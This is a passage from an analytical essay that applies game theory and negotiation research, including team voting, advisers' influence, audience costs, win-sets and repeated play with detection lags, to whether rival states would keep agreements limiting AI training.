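A more serious problem is that the probability of 0.4 can't stay fixed. If a rival knows how a government decides, it will adjust its own behavior, which changes what the officials gain by defecting and so changes their votes. The model by Kim and colleagues includes this feedback. It covers the last stages of a crisis, after one country has threatened another:

1. A fair coin toss determines whether the threatened country is strong or weak. Only that country knows the result.
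2. The threatened country escalates or concedes. If it concedes, it loses *a* and the country that made the threat gains *a*.
3. If it escalates, the other country fights or backs down. If the other country backs down, it loses *a* and the threatened country gains *a*.
4. If the other country fights, a strong threatened country gains *a* + *s* and its opponent loses *a* + *r*. A weak one loses *a* + *s* and its opponent gains *a* + *r*.

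A weak country that escalates is bluffing. In the first of the four games that Kim and colleagues studied, *a* is 10 and both *s* and *r* are 5, so a country loses 10 points if it concedes and 15 if it fights and is defeated.

The standard solution treats each country as one rational player. A strong country always escalates, because it gains whether or not the other side fights. A weak country bluffs with probability *r*/(2*a* + *r*), or one time in five, which leaves its opponent indifferent between fighting and backing down. The opponent fights with probability 2*a*/(2*a* + *s*), or four times in five, which leaves the weak country indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing.

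Kim and colleagues replace each player with a team. On average the members share the same payoffs, but each also has a private leaning towards one option or the other, which varies at random. In a government, it might be a general's confidence in a new weapon or a minister's dread of another war. The probability that a member votes to escalate is

v = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD))

where D is how much more escalating is worth than conceding on average, and λ is how closely votes follow the average payoffs. When λ is 0, votes are coin tosses. When it is very large, nearly everyone votes for the option with the higher average payoff.

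If the opponent fights nine times out of ten, bluffing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 15 = −12.5 and conceding is worth −10, so D is −2.5. With λ set at 0.16 for illustration, each member of a weak team votes to bluff with probability 0.40. By the arithmetic above, a team of five then bluffs 32 percent of the time under majority rule, and 92 percent of the time if one vote to bluff is enough.

The opponent won't keep fighting nine times out of ten, however. If weak teams bluff 92 percent of the time, escalation is very weak evidence of strength, and the opponent loses only 0.6 points on average by fighting, compared with 10 by backing down. If they bluff 32 percent of the time, the opponent loses about 7.8 by fighting, so it has less reason to fight. Its members change their votes, the weak team's members reconsider theirs, and so on. Kim and colleagues call the point where this stops a team equilibrium,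 in which each team votes with correct expectations of what the other will do.

Solving the equations for this game with λ at 0.16 gives the following rates:

| | Majority rule | One vote is enough to escalate or fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A member of a weak team votes to bluff | 49% | 31% |
| A weak team bluffs | 48% | 84% |
| The opposing team fights | 81% | Nearly 100% |

When one vote is enough, individual members become more cautious because the other side almost always fights, but the team bluffs more. It concedes 16 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent under majority rule. This difference depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.5 instead of 0.16, weak teams bluff 33 percent of the time when one vote is enough and 29 percent under majority rule. As λ grows without limit, behavior under both rules approaches the standard solution.

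Kim and colleagues tested the model in 19 sessions with volunteers from the subject pools of two University of California campuses. Participants played all four games for ten rounds each, either alone or in five-person teams that voted without talking. The games had different values of *s* and *r*, so the standard solution involved frequent bluffing or fighting in some games and little in others.

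When one vote was enough to fight, teams responding to an escalation fought significantly more often than under majority rule in all four games. Members of weak teams also voted to bluff significantly less often in all four, and in two games this made the teams themselves bluff significantly less. A rule that gives the most aggressive member control can therefore reduce bluffing, because members of weak teams expect a fight.

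With a single value of λ for every game and rule, the model accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the 24 rates of bluffing and fighting. The standard solution accounted for 12 percent and fitted the data worse than predicting 50 percent everywhere. Some of the model's success comes from choosing λ to fit these data. But in 12 of the 24 cases, the model predicts whether the rate will be above or below the standard solution whatever the value of λ, and all 12 predictions were correct.

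Teams also responded more strongly than individuals to differences in payoffs, which is more rational in one sense, but their behavior was no closer overall to the standard solution. The experiment is therefore evidence against expecting governments to follow that solution just because they employ committees of experts.

This supplies what Powell said was missing, a workable theory that derives what a group does from the individuals in it. But it covers only part of what Allison described. The theory's members have equal votes and, on average, the same interests, whereas Allison's officials belong to organizations with different goals. The theory also leaves out the discussion that cabinets have before they decide.

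Communication within a group also affects how it votes. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which a poll or a chat before the vote led members to bandwagon towards agreement. When the temptation to defect was relatively weak, teams in that experiment cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma than individuals did, whereas earlier experiments had found that teams cooperated less. It would therefore be unsafe to raise a forecast of defection by a fixed amount just because governments are groups.

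### Advisers and presidents

American presidents listen to their advisers and then decide without a vote, so any rule for combining the advisers' opinions has to come from evidence about real meetings. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They divided the records into more than 100,000 uninterrupted stretches of speech by 1,134 people.

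The researchers wanted to know whether hawkish advisers lead to more confrontational policy. They estimated hawkishness from biography so that the measure wouldn't depend on the decisions they were trying to explain. Using a Cold War survey of American foreign policy elites, they trained a statistical model to predict answers about the use of force from characteristics such as party, education and combat experience. They then applied the model to the people in the meetings. They also recorded 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative.

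Jost and colleagues compared three accounts of whether and how a group's traits shape policy. In the first, the group's traits have no effect, either because the international system determines what states do or because group decisions are too complex to trace to individuals. In the second, only the leader's views matter. In the third, their own, advisers' views matter because uncertain leaders depend on them for information and recommendations.

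The records support the third account. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of what presidents said was a request for information or opinions, and 64 percent of the meetings included some disagreement. Hawkish advisers were more likely to recommend confrontation. With each adviser weighted by how much he or she spoke, moving from the most dovish group to the most hawkish raised the predicted number of conflictual decisions per meeting from 0.14 to 0.42. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference.

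Comparing the two extremes of the hawkishness scale exaggerates the effect of a normal reshuffle. The published coefficient implies that a shift of 0.1 on this 0-to-1 scale raises the expected number of conflictual decisions by about 35 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 12 to 62 percent). The finding about presidents is much less secure because there were only eight of them, so one unusual president could have hidden a real effect.

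The main threat to the result is that presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to hear. Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. If presidents who had already decided on confrontation invited hawks, the hawks would appear influential even if they had not changed the decision.

Jost and colleagues address this problem in several ways. They compare meetings within the same administration and adjust for the subject under discussion. They also find at least five times as much variation in hawkishness within administrations as between them, which is hard to explain if presidents simply hired people like themselves. In a separate analysis that doesn't use the meetings, they find that the United States entered more militarized disputes in months when the senior members of the National Security Council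 were more hawkish, regardless of who was invited to speak. This evidence is weaker than randomly assigning advisers would provide, but taken together it makes it unlikely that advisers had no influence.

The study also tests the idea that advisers' views depend on the offices they hold. As expected, chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state. But some secretaries of state, such as Alexander Haig, were far more hawkish than others, such as Cyrus Vance. The effect of advisers' views remained after the researchers adjusted for how many participants came from the Defense Department, the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies. Affiliation also seemed to matter. In the main analysis, each additional participant from the Defense Department was associated with about 14 percent more conflictual decisions. Allison's followers are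 therefore right that offices shape policy, but the views of the people who hold those offices matter too.

This suggests that a forecast about AI should consider the people who do most of the talking in the room, as well as the president or general secretary. A new national security adviser could justify revising the forecast even if the leader and the military balance stay the same. The revision should be modest, because the study's conflictual decisions are mostly threats, deployments and similar acts rather than broken agreements. A hawk might support a limit on AI training if it froze his country's lead, then want to withdraw once the rival caught up.

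The method would be difficult to apply to both sides of an agreement. Jost and colleagues believe theirs is the most complete collection of foreign policy meeting records for any country, and their measure of hawkishness depends on a survey of that country's elites. An analyst can find out whether a Chinese official served in the army or studied abroad. But without a similar survey in China, she would have to guess how that background relates to his views on the use of force, and without meeting records, she wouldn't know how much he speaks in meetings.

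## Negotiators who answer to audiences

Leaders have to satisfy more people than their advisers. Legislators may have to approve an agreement, and voters, party colleagues and allies will judge whoever made it. This audience can reward or punish the negotiator. Anonymous laboratory players have no audience and keep whatever they win, whereas a negotiator's decisions affect other people's security.

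### A game at home and a game abroad

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, treats such a negotiator as playing two games at once, one abroad and one at home. She needs terms that the other government will accept and that her own constituents will ratify, either by a formal vote or informally by going along with the deal. Putnam calls the set of terms that would win ratification in a country its "win-set". Two countries can conclude an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

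Suppose two states are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's largest data centers. State A wants many inspections, but its government would accept as few as 4. State B wants few, but its government would accept as many as 10. Now suppose any deal also needs approval from A's legislature, which insists on at least 8, and from B's ruling party, which will accept at most 6.

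| Who has a veto | Lowest number A can accept | Highest number B can accept | Possible agreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 4 | 10 | 4 to 10 |
| A's legislature | 8 | 10 | 8 to 10 |
| B's ruling party | 4 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Both | 8 | 6 | None |

If the governments always settle in the middle of the range, they agree on 7 inspections when nobody has a veto, on 9 when only A's legislature has one, and on 5 when only B's party does. So a veto helps the government it constrains, as long as the other side has none. Putnam takes this point from Schelling, who argued that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to concede. With both vetoes, there is no deal, even though both governments would rather have any number from 4 to 10 than no agreement. An analyst who knew only the two leaders' preferences, however precisely, would have wrongly forecast a treaty.

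Governments can sometimes reopen the range by offering something in return for support. *The Ratification Premium*, which combines formal theory with historical cases, argues that dovish presidents can overcome the constraints of their reputation by making deals with other elites. In the example, A's legislature might accept 6 inspections if the president also funded satellites to look for hidden data centers. The two ranges would then meet at 6.

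The negotiators also have to guess where the limits are. If A's legislature might insist on at least 5, 6, 7 or 8 inspections with equal probability, a treaty that allows 6 has an even chance of failing. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* discusses the Versailles Treaty, which Woodrow Wilson helped to negotiate in 1919 and the US Senate then refused to approve. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the leader meant to keep the bargain but couldn't deliver it. To predict it, a forecaster needs a count of likely votes, and laboratory findings about how much people dislike betrayal have no bearing on that count.

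### Adding constituents to the laboratory

In *Constituent's Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations* (Benton and Druckman, 1974), 80 pairs of female undergraduates bargained over how to divide rewards. Some bargained only for themselves, and others for themselves and a constituent. The experimenters told some of these representatives that the constituent expected them to win, others that the constituent expected them to cooperate, and the rest nothing about the constituent's expectations.

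Representing somebody tended to make the bargaining more competitive, but less so when constituents pressed at least one of the two representatives to cooperate. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that representatives without instructions bargained much like those told to compete. The paper connects this with Gruder's finding that representatives think their constituents care far more about winning than the representatives themselves do. If representatives are wrong about this, constituents who would welcome a compromise could change the outcome just by telling their negotiator.

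Being watched has a similar effect to instructions. In *Looking Tough*, Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979) found that negotiators bargained more contentiously when a constituent watched them, and reached deals worth less to the two sides combined. A 1981 follow-up by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer separated being watched from being accountable, which means having to answer to constituents who evaluate or reward the negotiator. *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's work by Linda Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues (2020), reports that being watched reduced cooperation even when constituents didn't hold their representative accountable for the settlement. Gelfand and Realo report that highly accountable negotiators in the 1981 study also made more threats, committed themselves to positions, tried to dominate the other side, and ended with worse outcomes.

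*Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* (Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, 1984) found the opposite effect under some conditions. When negotiators expected to cooperate with each other in future, those who were accountable to constituents did better together than those who weren't. A plausible reason is that representatives who want to please their constituents need a result to show them, and a good working relationship makes a settlement the easiest result to get. An AI agreement that requires years of joint technical work might put negotiators in this position, but an agreement that both governments see as a truce before the next race would not.

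### How large the effects are

Daniel Druckman combined the results of several decades of such experiments. The working-paper version of his analysis, *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman 1993), covers more than 70 bargaining experiments, most of them lasting no more than two hours, and expresses each effect as a correlation. Representing a group instead of oneself had an average correlation of 0.24 with refusing to yield, which is about half a standard deviation. If half of all negotiators in an experiment compromised, a correlation of that size would mean that 62 percent of those bargaining for themselves did so, compared with 38 percent of representatives.

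| Condition that reduces compromise | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Planning a strategy beforehand instead of studying the issues | 0.39 |
| A competitive instead of a cooperative view of the negotiation | 0.39 |
| An audience instead of private talks | 0.28 |
| Representing a group instead of oneself | 0.24 |

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's study pulls the last figure down, because its correlation was −0.46. Without it the average would be 0.30.

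Druckman used these results to dispute a claim by Robert Blake and Jane Mouton that loyalty to the group is the main reason representatives refuse to compromise. The results also show that whether negotiators see the talks as competitive or cooperative makes more difference than whether they have constituents, though constituents are one source of that view. In one of the strongest experiments, by Organ, teammates who ranked above the negotiator told him just before the talks which approach they wanted, and the correlation was 0.66. Since every government has an audience, it is more useful for a forecaster to know whether that audience wants a deal.

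The effects vary a lot between experiments. Druckman found effects of representation as different as 0.05 and 0.53. The highest comes from research on how children divide resources, in which each child's teammates were present during the bargaining. The largest effect of an audience, 0.39, comes from an experiment by Brown in which people had to describe embarrassing feelings in front of evaluators. Neither situation is much like a summit, though officials no doubt also try to avoid embarrassment.

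After comparing the strongest and weakest experiments, Druckman suggested that representatives are most stubborn when they answer to superiors. *Negotiation in Leader and Delegate Groups* (Hermann and Kogan, 1967) compared ten groups of leaders with ten groups of delegates whose initial positions matched. Hermann and Kogan expected the leaders to reach agreement more easily because they had more authority. In Druckman's analysis, the delegates did yield less, but they took no longer on average. Some delegate groups finished quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones included the delegates who were least satisfied with their leaders.

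The published version, *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1994), treats accountability as a separate, ninth condition and gives that suggestion less support. Strong pressure to be accountable did not make the effects larger, and visibility was now one of the two weakest influences. A forecaster should therefore not assume that negotiators become steadily more rigid as more people hold them to account.

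Experiments that test one pressure at a time may still understate the combined effect of several. Druckman tested this in his simulated environmental conference, with scientists and experienced diplomats as the delegates. In one version, many conditions favored compromise at once, and in another they all worked against it. The difference between the versions corresponded to a correlation of 0.59, compared with an average of 0.31 for conditions that experimenters had tested one at a time. Participants also rated what had made them more or less flexible. They rated media coverage as particularly important in the later stages, and being the delegation's primary representative as unimportant. These ratings are weaker evidence than the correlation because they are participants' opinions about their own behavior.

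Teams and deadlines also complicate the comparison with real delegations. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, replicated the finding that accountable negotiators compete when they bargain alone, but members of teams shared the pressure and each felt little responsibility for the outcome. The usual experiment with one representative on each side may therefore exaggerate the effect of accountability on a large delegation. In a game with the payoffs of Chicken, *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* found that time pressure made people less competitive when they bargained only for themselves, but that its effect depended on whether they were accountable to constituents. A deadline that makes students less competitive in the laboratory may therefore not have the same effect on ministers at a summit.

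### Whose standards the audience applies

Gelfand and Realo think accountability makes negotiators do whatever their audience considers proper, which may not be to compete. Most earlier experiments, they say, used white, middle-class Americans, for whom competing is proper. They tested their view in a bargaining experiment with Caucasian and Asian American students, and in a second study in which American and Estonian students judged a scenario. In both studies, the effect of accountability depended on how collectivist the negotiators were, meaning how far they defined themselves by their relationships and groups.

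Gelfand and Realo's argument explains why accountability can make negotiators either more or less cooperative, and it fits Benton and Druckman's finding that negotiators cooperate more when their constituents want cooperation. It doesn't imply that Chinese negotiators will become more cooperative when Beijing watches them closely. Gelfand and Realo say that collectivist norms favor harmony with similar others, especially members of the same group, and a rival power is neither. Their study also compared individual students within one country, and differences between governments may not follow the same pattern.

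Audiences also choose who negotiates. Most of these experiments assign the role of representative, but *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski et al., 2016) reports an experiment in which players elected theirs. It used a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a common fund over several rounds and all risk losing the money they have kept if the fund misses its target. Representatives decided for their groups, whose members could re-elect them or vote them out after each game.

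Players preferred to elect selfish representatives. These representatives steadily contributed less than their share, and the fairer players made up nearly all the shortfall to avoid losing everything. Everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained most. So voters who choose a hard bargainer may be acting sensibly, and the result need not be a disaster.

However, this strategy works only if there is somebody to exploit. In a climate negotiation with many countries, a few generous ones can compensate for a stubborn one. If two states lead in AI and both choose stubborn leaders, there may be no fair player left to compensate for them.

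### The price of a broken promise

These experiments all end when the bargaining does, so they can't show whether an audience makes a negotiator keep a deal. The best-known argument that it does comes from research on military threats. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers an "audience cost" at home. This risk discourages bluffing, so a rival has reason to believe the threat. Fearon expected these costs to be higher in democracies, which would make their threats more credible.

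The same logic should apply to promises. If a president signs a limit on AI training on live television and then breaks it, voters can see that the president broke a promise.

Michael Tomz tested the first step of the argument in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using survey experiments with American adults. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict. In another, he threatened to use force and then didn't. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat, and their disapproval was stronger the further he had escalated before backing down.

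Random assignment makes this good evidence that some people dislike inconsistency for its own sake. But the survey highlighted the inconsistency and gave respondents no spokesman's explanation for it and no other issue on which to judge the president. A broken AI limit also differs from an empty threat because evading a limit could make a country stronger, while backing down from a threat makes it look weak.

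In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard drew a more skeptical conclusion from actual crises. They argued that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to commit them to act, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is right than whether it matches an earlier statement. In *Audience Costs* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers. He found little evidence that governments gave way because they saw that a democratic opponent had made a public commitment it could not easily abandon.

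Fearon's defenders can reply that historians find few leaders who were punished for empty threats because leaders who expect punishment rarely make them. That is a reasonable answer to critics who count punished leaders, but a weaker one to Trachtenberg, who asked what the opponents believed. A cost that opponents didn't notice couldn't have made a threat more credible to them. The reply doesn't fully answer Snyder and Borghard either, because leaders who can always word a commitment vaguely can avoid the cost and still bluff.

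The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Voters may well dislike a broken commitment, as in Tomz's surveys, but seldom enough to outweigh their opinion of the policy. Public support for an AI agreement's limits therefore matters more to a forecast than how formally the agreement was signed.

### What an audience wants and what it can see

Let g be what a leader gains by breaking an agreement, d the probability that the public finds out, and a the political harm to the leader if it does. The leader breaks the agreement if g is larger than d × a.

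With the payoffs from the first section, betraying a restrained rival is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3, so the gain from betrayal, g, is 2. If the political penalty is 5, the leader complies when the chance that the public learns of a violation is above 40 percent and cheats when it is below. Greater visibility makes her more likely to comply.

The leaders who disliked betrayal so much that it was worth only 2 to them have a g of −1, and left alone they would keep the agreement. But the public might see the limits as a surrender and reward a leader for breaking them, so that a is −3. A leader who breaks the agreement openly then loses 1 and gains 3. Visibility usually restrains people in Levitt and List's model, but here it leads a government that would have complied to defect.

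Secret talks hide some of the bargaining from the audience. Druckman notes that international negotiators have long thought a concession looks less bad if they make it in private, and that neither side expects to get concessions in a formal public conference. Secrecy may therefore help two governments find an overlap between their win-sets, but it can't create one. If a legislature has to vote, its members will eventually see the terms.

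A secret agreement avoids the vote but also removes the domestic penalty, since voters can't punish a leader for breaking a promise they have never heard of. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy privately assured the Soviet government that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The missiles were gone within months, but most Americans didn't learn of the promise for years, so fear of voters can't explain why it was kept. The audience that mattered was the Soviet government, which could see whether the missiles were still there.

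A forbidden training run is much harder to see than a missile. It takes place inside a building that may also be used for permitted work, and voters cannot tell the difference. Foreign intelligence agencies might be able to, but they may not want to reveal how they know, and the accused government can deny the violation to a public inclined to believe its own side. The d that matters for domestic punishment can therefore be far lower than the probability that the rival detects the violation. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, and the public would then learn of it and believe it one time in five, d is 0.1, and a political penalty of 5 deters only violations worth less than 0.5.

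Employees of the laboratory doing the work are another, better informed audience, but they can punish a violation only by leaking it or refusing to take part. Inspectors who publish their findings would do more to raise d. Whether publication is wise depends on what the public wants. If most people want the limits to hold, publication discourages cheating, but if they mainly want to win, a published report that the rival has cheated could give a leader an excuse to withdraw.

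## Time horizons and repeated play

Besides voters and inspectors, the rival can punish a broken agreement by breaking it in return. This threat matters only if the two sides will deal with each other again, so it has no effect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. When the game repeats, a player has to weigh what he gains by defecting now against the cooperation he will lose later.

### When retaliation is enough

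Suppose two players with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 play repeatedly, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. This continuation probability acts as the weight a player places on the future. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ now, because that round may not happen, and a payoff of 3 in the round after that is worth 3δ².

Let both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Against such a partner, a player who always cooperates gets R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

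δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For these payoffs, the "retaliation threshold" is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Below it, no threat can keep two self-interested players cooperating, because no strategy punishes defection more harshly than grim trigger.

The formula leaves out S because it assumes that neither player doubts the other. A player with doubts has to consider what she loses by cooperating with somebody who defects. If she thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect every time, following grim trigger is at least as good for her as always defecting when

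δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S)

With these payoffs, this "trust threshold" is δ = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, players can sustain cooperation only if each thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate. Cooperating is worthwhile if the partner will cooperate with probability at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This required probability falls from 1 when δ is 0.5 to 1/2 at 0.6 and 1/7 at 0.8.

Even well above both thresholds, two players who each expect the other to defect will keep defecting, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A forecaster can therefore use the theory to determine when lasting cooperation is possible, but not whether it will happen.

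### What experienced players do

In experiments on this question, a computer decides at random after each round whether the pair will play another. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) reanalyzed data from many of these experiments in their survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The 2016 manuscript covers 2,415 people in 15 papers, with 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Most participants played many repeated games, usually with a different partner each time.

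The survey gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game, depending on whether the continuation probability was above each threshold:

| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the retaliation threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Above the retaliation threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the trust threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
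| Above the trust threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Both thresholds separate high cooperation from low, and the trust threshold does it slightly better. When the continuation probability was between the two, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. In one experiment, the payoffs put the retaliation threshold at 0.40 and the trust threshold at 0.61. With those payoffs, an estimated 76 percent of players always defected when the continuation probability was 0.5, compared with 11 percent when it was 0.75.

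Passing the trust threshold does not guarantee cooperation either. Two treatments (versions of the game) had a continuation probability of 0.875, above both thresholds. In the first, 86 percent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game, but in the second only about a third did. Players lost much more by cooperating with a defector in the second treatment, so they needed to be at least 35 percent sure that their partner would cooperate, compared with 5 percent in the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation only where players need very little confidence in each other. The economists Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, who cite the survey, still consider it unclear exactly what determines cooperation.

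A higher continuation probability raises cooperation much more when players have experience. When Roth and Murnighan introduced the random ending in 1978, increasing the probability from 0.105 to 0.895 raised cooperation only from 19 to 36 percent. Their participants played a single repeated game at each probability, against a programmed opponent. For the same payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that this change raises cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth.

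Players learn, in part, how other people behave. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. Most players followed one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both depend on what the partner does. Similarly, people in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had.

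### Games with a known end

If both players know which round is the last, theory predicts that they will never cooperate. In a ten-round game, both defect in the tenth round because there is no later round in which the other player could retaliate. Because they can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed data from five earlier experiments with 340 people and ran a new experiment. In the older data, first-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games and low in four-round games, but in games of eight or ten rounds it rose with experience, contrary to the theory. Last-round cooperation was low or soon became low in most treatments.

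With experience, people learned to cooperate up to a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and then to defect. Once they played this way, the first defection came earlier as they played more games. Learning therefore seems to go in the direction the theory predicts, but not at the predicted speed. In Embrey and colleagues' simulations, some cooperation persisted even after long experience when the payoffs favored it.

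Embrey and colleagues suggest that people cooperate more in longer games because extra rounds increase what two cooperators can earn together, but not what a player risks by cooperating first. A more natural explanation is that people can't reason back through so many rounds. In their new experiment, Embrey and colleagues compared games of different lengths in which cooperating was equally valuable, and first-round cooperation was similar.

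An AI agreement with a fixed expiry date should be most at risk of violation near the end. Governments could reduce the risk by negotiating a renewal several years early, though each would have to believe that the other wanted one.

### What counts as a round

A round in a laboratory game takes seconds, and both players see the result at once. Between states, a round lasts from a violation until the rival's response. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, calls this interval the detection lag, though it includes the time needed to respond as well as to notice.

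Suppose that leaders give next year 0.8 of the weight they give this year. They might reach this figure by discounting next year's benefits by 10 percent and seeing a 10 percent chance that the agreement will no longer matter by then, since 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.8. If each side can detect and answer a violation within a year, the weight on the next round is 0.8, well above both thresholds. If this takes three years, the weight is 0.8³, or 0.512. That is just above the retaliation threshold of 0.5 but below the trust threshold of 0.6. (A three-year round multiplies all four payoffs by the same number, so the thresholds stay where they were.)

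The leaders are as patient as before, but with slower detection they need much more confidence in the rival. With yearly detection, restraint is worthwhile if they think there is at least a 14 percent chance that the rival will also restrain itself and keep doing so as long as they do. With detection every three years, they need to be 91 percent sure, and few governments are that sure of an adversary. For these payoffs and a yearly weight of 0.8, retaliation can deter cheating only if the lag is at most 3.1 years. If the leaders see a 50 percent chance that the rival will reciprocate, restraint is the better choice only if the lag is at most 2.3 years.

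Better intelligence may not let a state respond to cheating quickly enough. A state that has dismantled its largest data centers could find a rival's hidden training run within a year and still need two more years to restart its own program. Keeping some idle capacity would let it respond faster, but the rival might see that capacity as preparation for cheating.

Unequal terms make the problem worse. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to one state and only 2 to the other, their retaliation thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75. At a yearly weight of 0.8, the state with the worse deal has reason to comply only if its rival can retaliate against a violation within about 15 months. Fearon adds that a state that suffers more from having no agreement will accept worse terms.

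The lag also determines how many rounds an agreement lasts. A six-year treaty with a three-year lag has only two rounds, and cooperation was close to zero in the two-round experiments.

### Departing leaders, false alarms and decisive leads

So far the yearly weight has been a state's, but leaders make the decisions, and many will be gone before the rival can retaliate. Suppose a president cares only about what happens while she is in office and has a 25 percent chance of leaving each year. Her yearly weight is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. This just reaches the trust threshold when the lag is one year, but a two-year lag reduces it to 0.36, below both thresholds. If she is in her final year, any retaliation will fall on her successor. The patience that LeVeck's elites showed in the laboratory wouldn't help, because even a patient leader like her gives no weight to what happens after she leaves.

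Few leaders are that indifferent to their party, their country or their place in history, so the right figure is probably between 0.6 and 0.8. It is hard to be more precise. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) quotes Ripsman and Levy's view that leaders' time horizons are "extremely difficult to measure". Jost and colleagues find that advisers influence policy, which suggests that officials who expect to stay for decades could lengthen a departing leader's horizon.

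Retaliation also requires knowing what the other side did. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed players' choices up to one time in eight. Partners saw only the result, so they couldn't tell an accident from a betrayal. When the gains from cooperation were large enough, players still cooperated often. Many didn't retaliate against a first defection, or returned to cooperating after punishing one.

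Grim trigger works badly when monitoring produces false alarms. If each state's intelligence service wrongly reports a violation one year in eight, the chance that neither raises a false alarm in five years is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26 percent. Two governments following grim trigger would therefore probably end an agreement that neither had broken.

A government could avoid this by waiting for a second report before it retaliates, but a real cheater would then gain for two rounds instead of one. With yearly detection, the weight on what follows those two rounds is 0.8², or 0.64, which still passes both thresholds. With detection every three years it is 0.512², or 0.26, and the cheater has little to fear. States can afford to forgive apparent violations only if they detect real ones quickly. (They would also need to count reports over several years, because a rival that knew they acted only on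 consecutive reports could cheat in every other round.)

A technological lead could remove the threat of retaliation altogether. Suppose that cheating for one round has a probability w of giving the cheater a permanent lead, so that it gets 5 in every later round and the other side can do nothing about it. Otherwise the rival retaliates as before. Working through the same comparison, cheating doesn't pay as long as

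δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With yearly detection, retaliation still deters cheating if 0.8(1 − w) is at least 0.5, which means w can be no more than 37.5 percent. With detection every three years, w can be no more than about 2 percent. A longer lag also gives the cheater more time to build a lead, which raises w. The disagreement over whether a lead in AI would be decisive therefore matters most when verification is slow.

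The mere expectation of a decisive shift in power can shorten time horizons. Tingley cites Stephen Van Evera's argument that cooperation failed in 1914 partly because many Europeans thought that war or a peaceful change in the balance of power would soon settle who controlled the continent. Officials who expect advanced AI to settle the rivalry between their countries within a few years may put little weight on what happens afterwards and act as if the last round were near, even if they are wrong about the technology.

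### Why a long future can prevent agreement

All this concerns whether states will keep an agreement they already have. Fearon argues that a long future makes agreements easier to keep but can make them harder to reach, because the terms will matter for longer.

In his model, two states choose between two versions of an agreement. Both prefer either version to none, but each has a different favorite. Neither will propose a compromise, so each waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. The state that holds out longer gets its favorite version from then on. When leaders care more about the future, they value those lasting terms more and mind the delay less, so both hold out longer.

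Let x and y be the values of the better and the worse deal to one of the states, c₁ and c₂ the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If the dispute isn't settled at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 0.1. With these values, the average delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. Halving r doubles the average delay. These figures are for the model's least efficient equilibrium, and the states agree sooner in others.

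Together, the two arguments imply that a longer future makes agreements easier to enforce but can delay reaching them. The lags below are based on the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the delays on Fearon's example.

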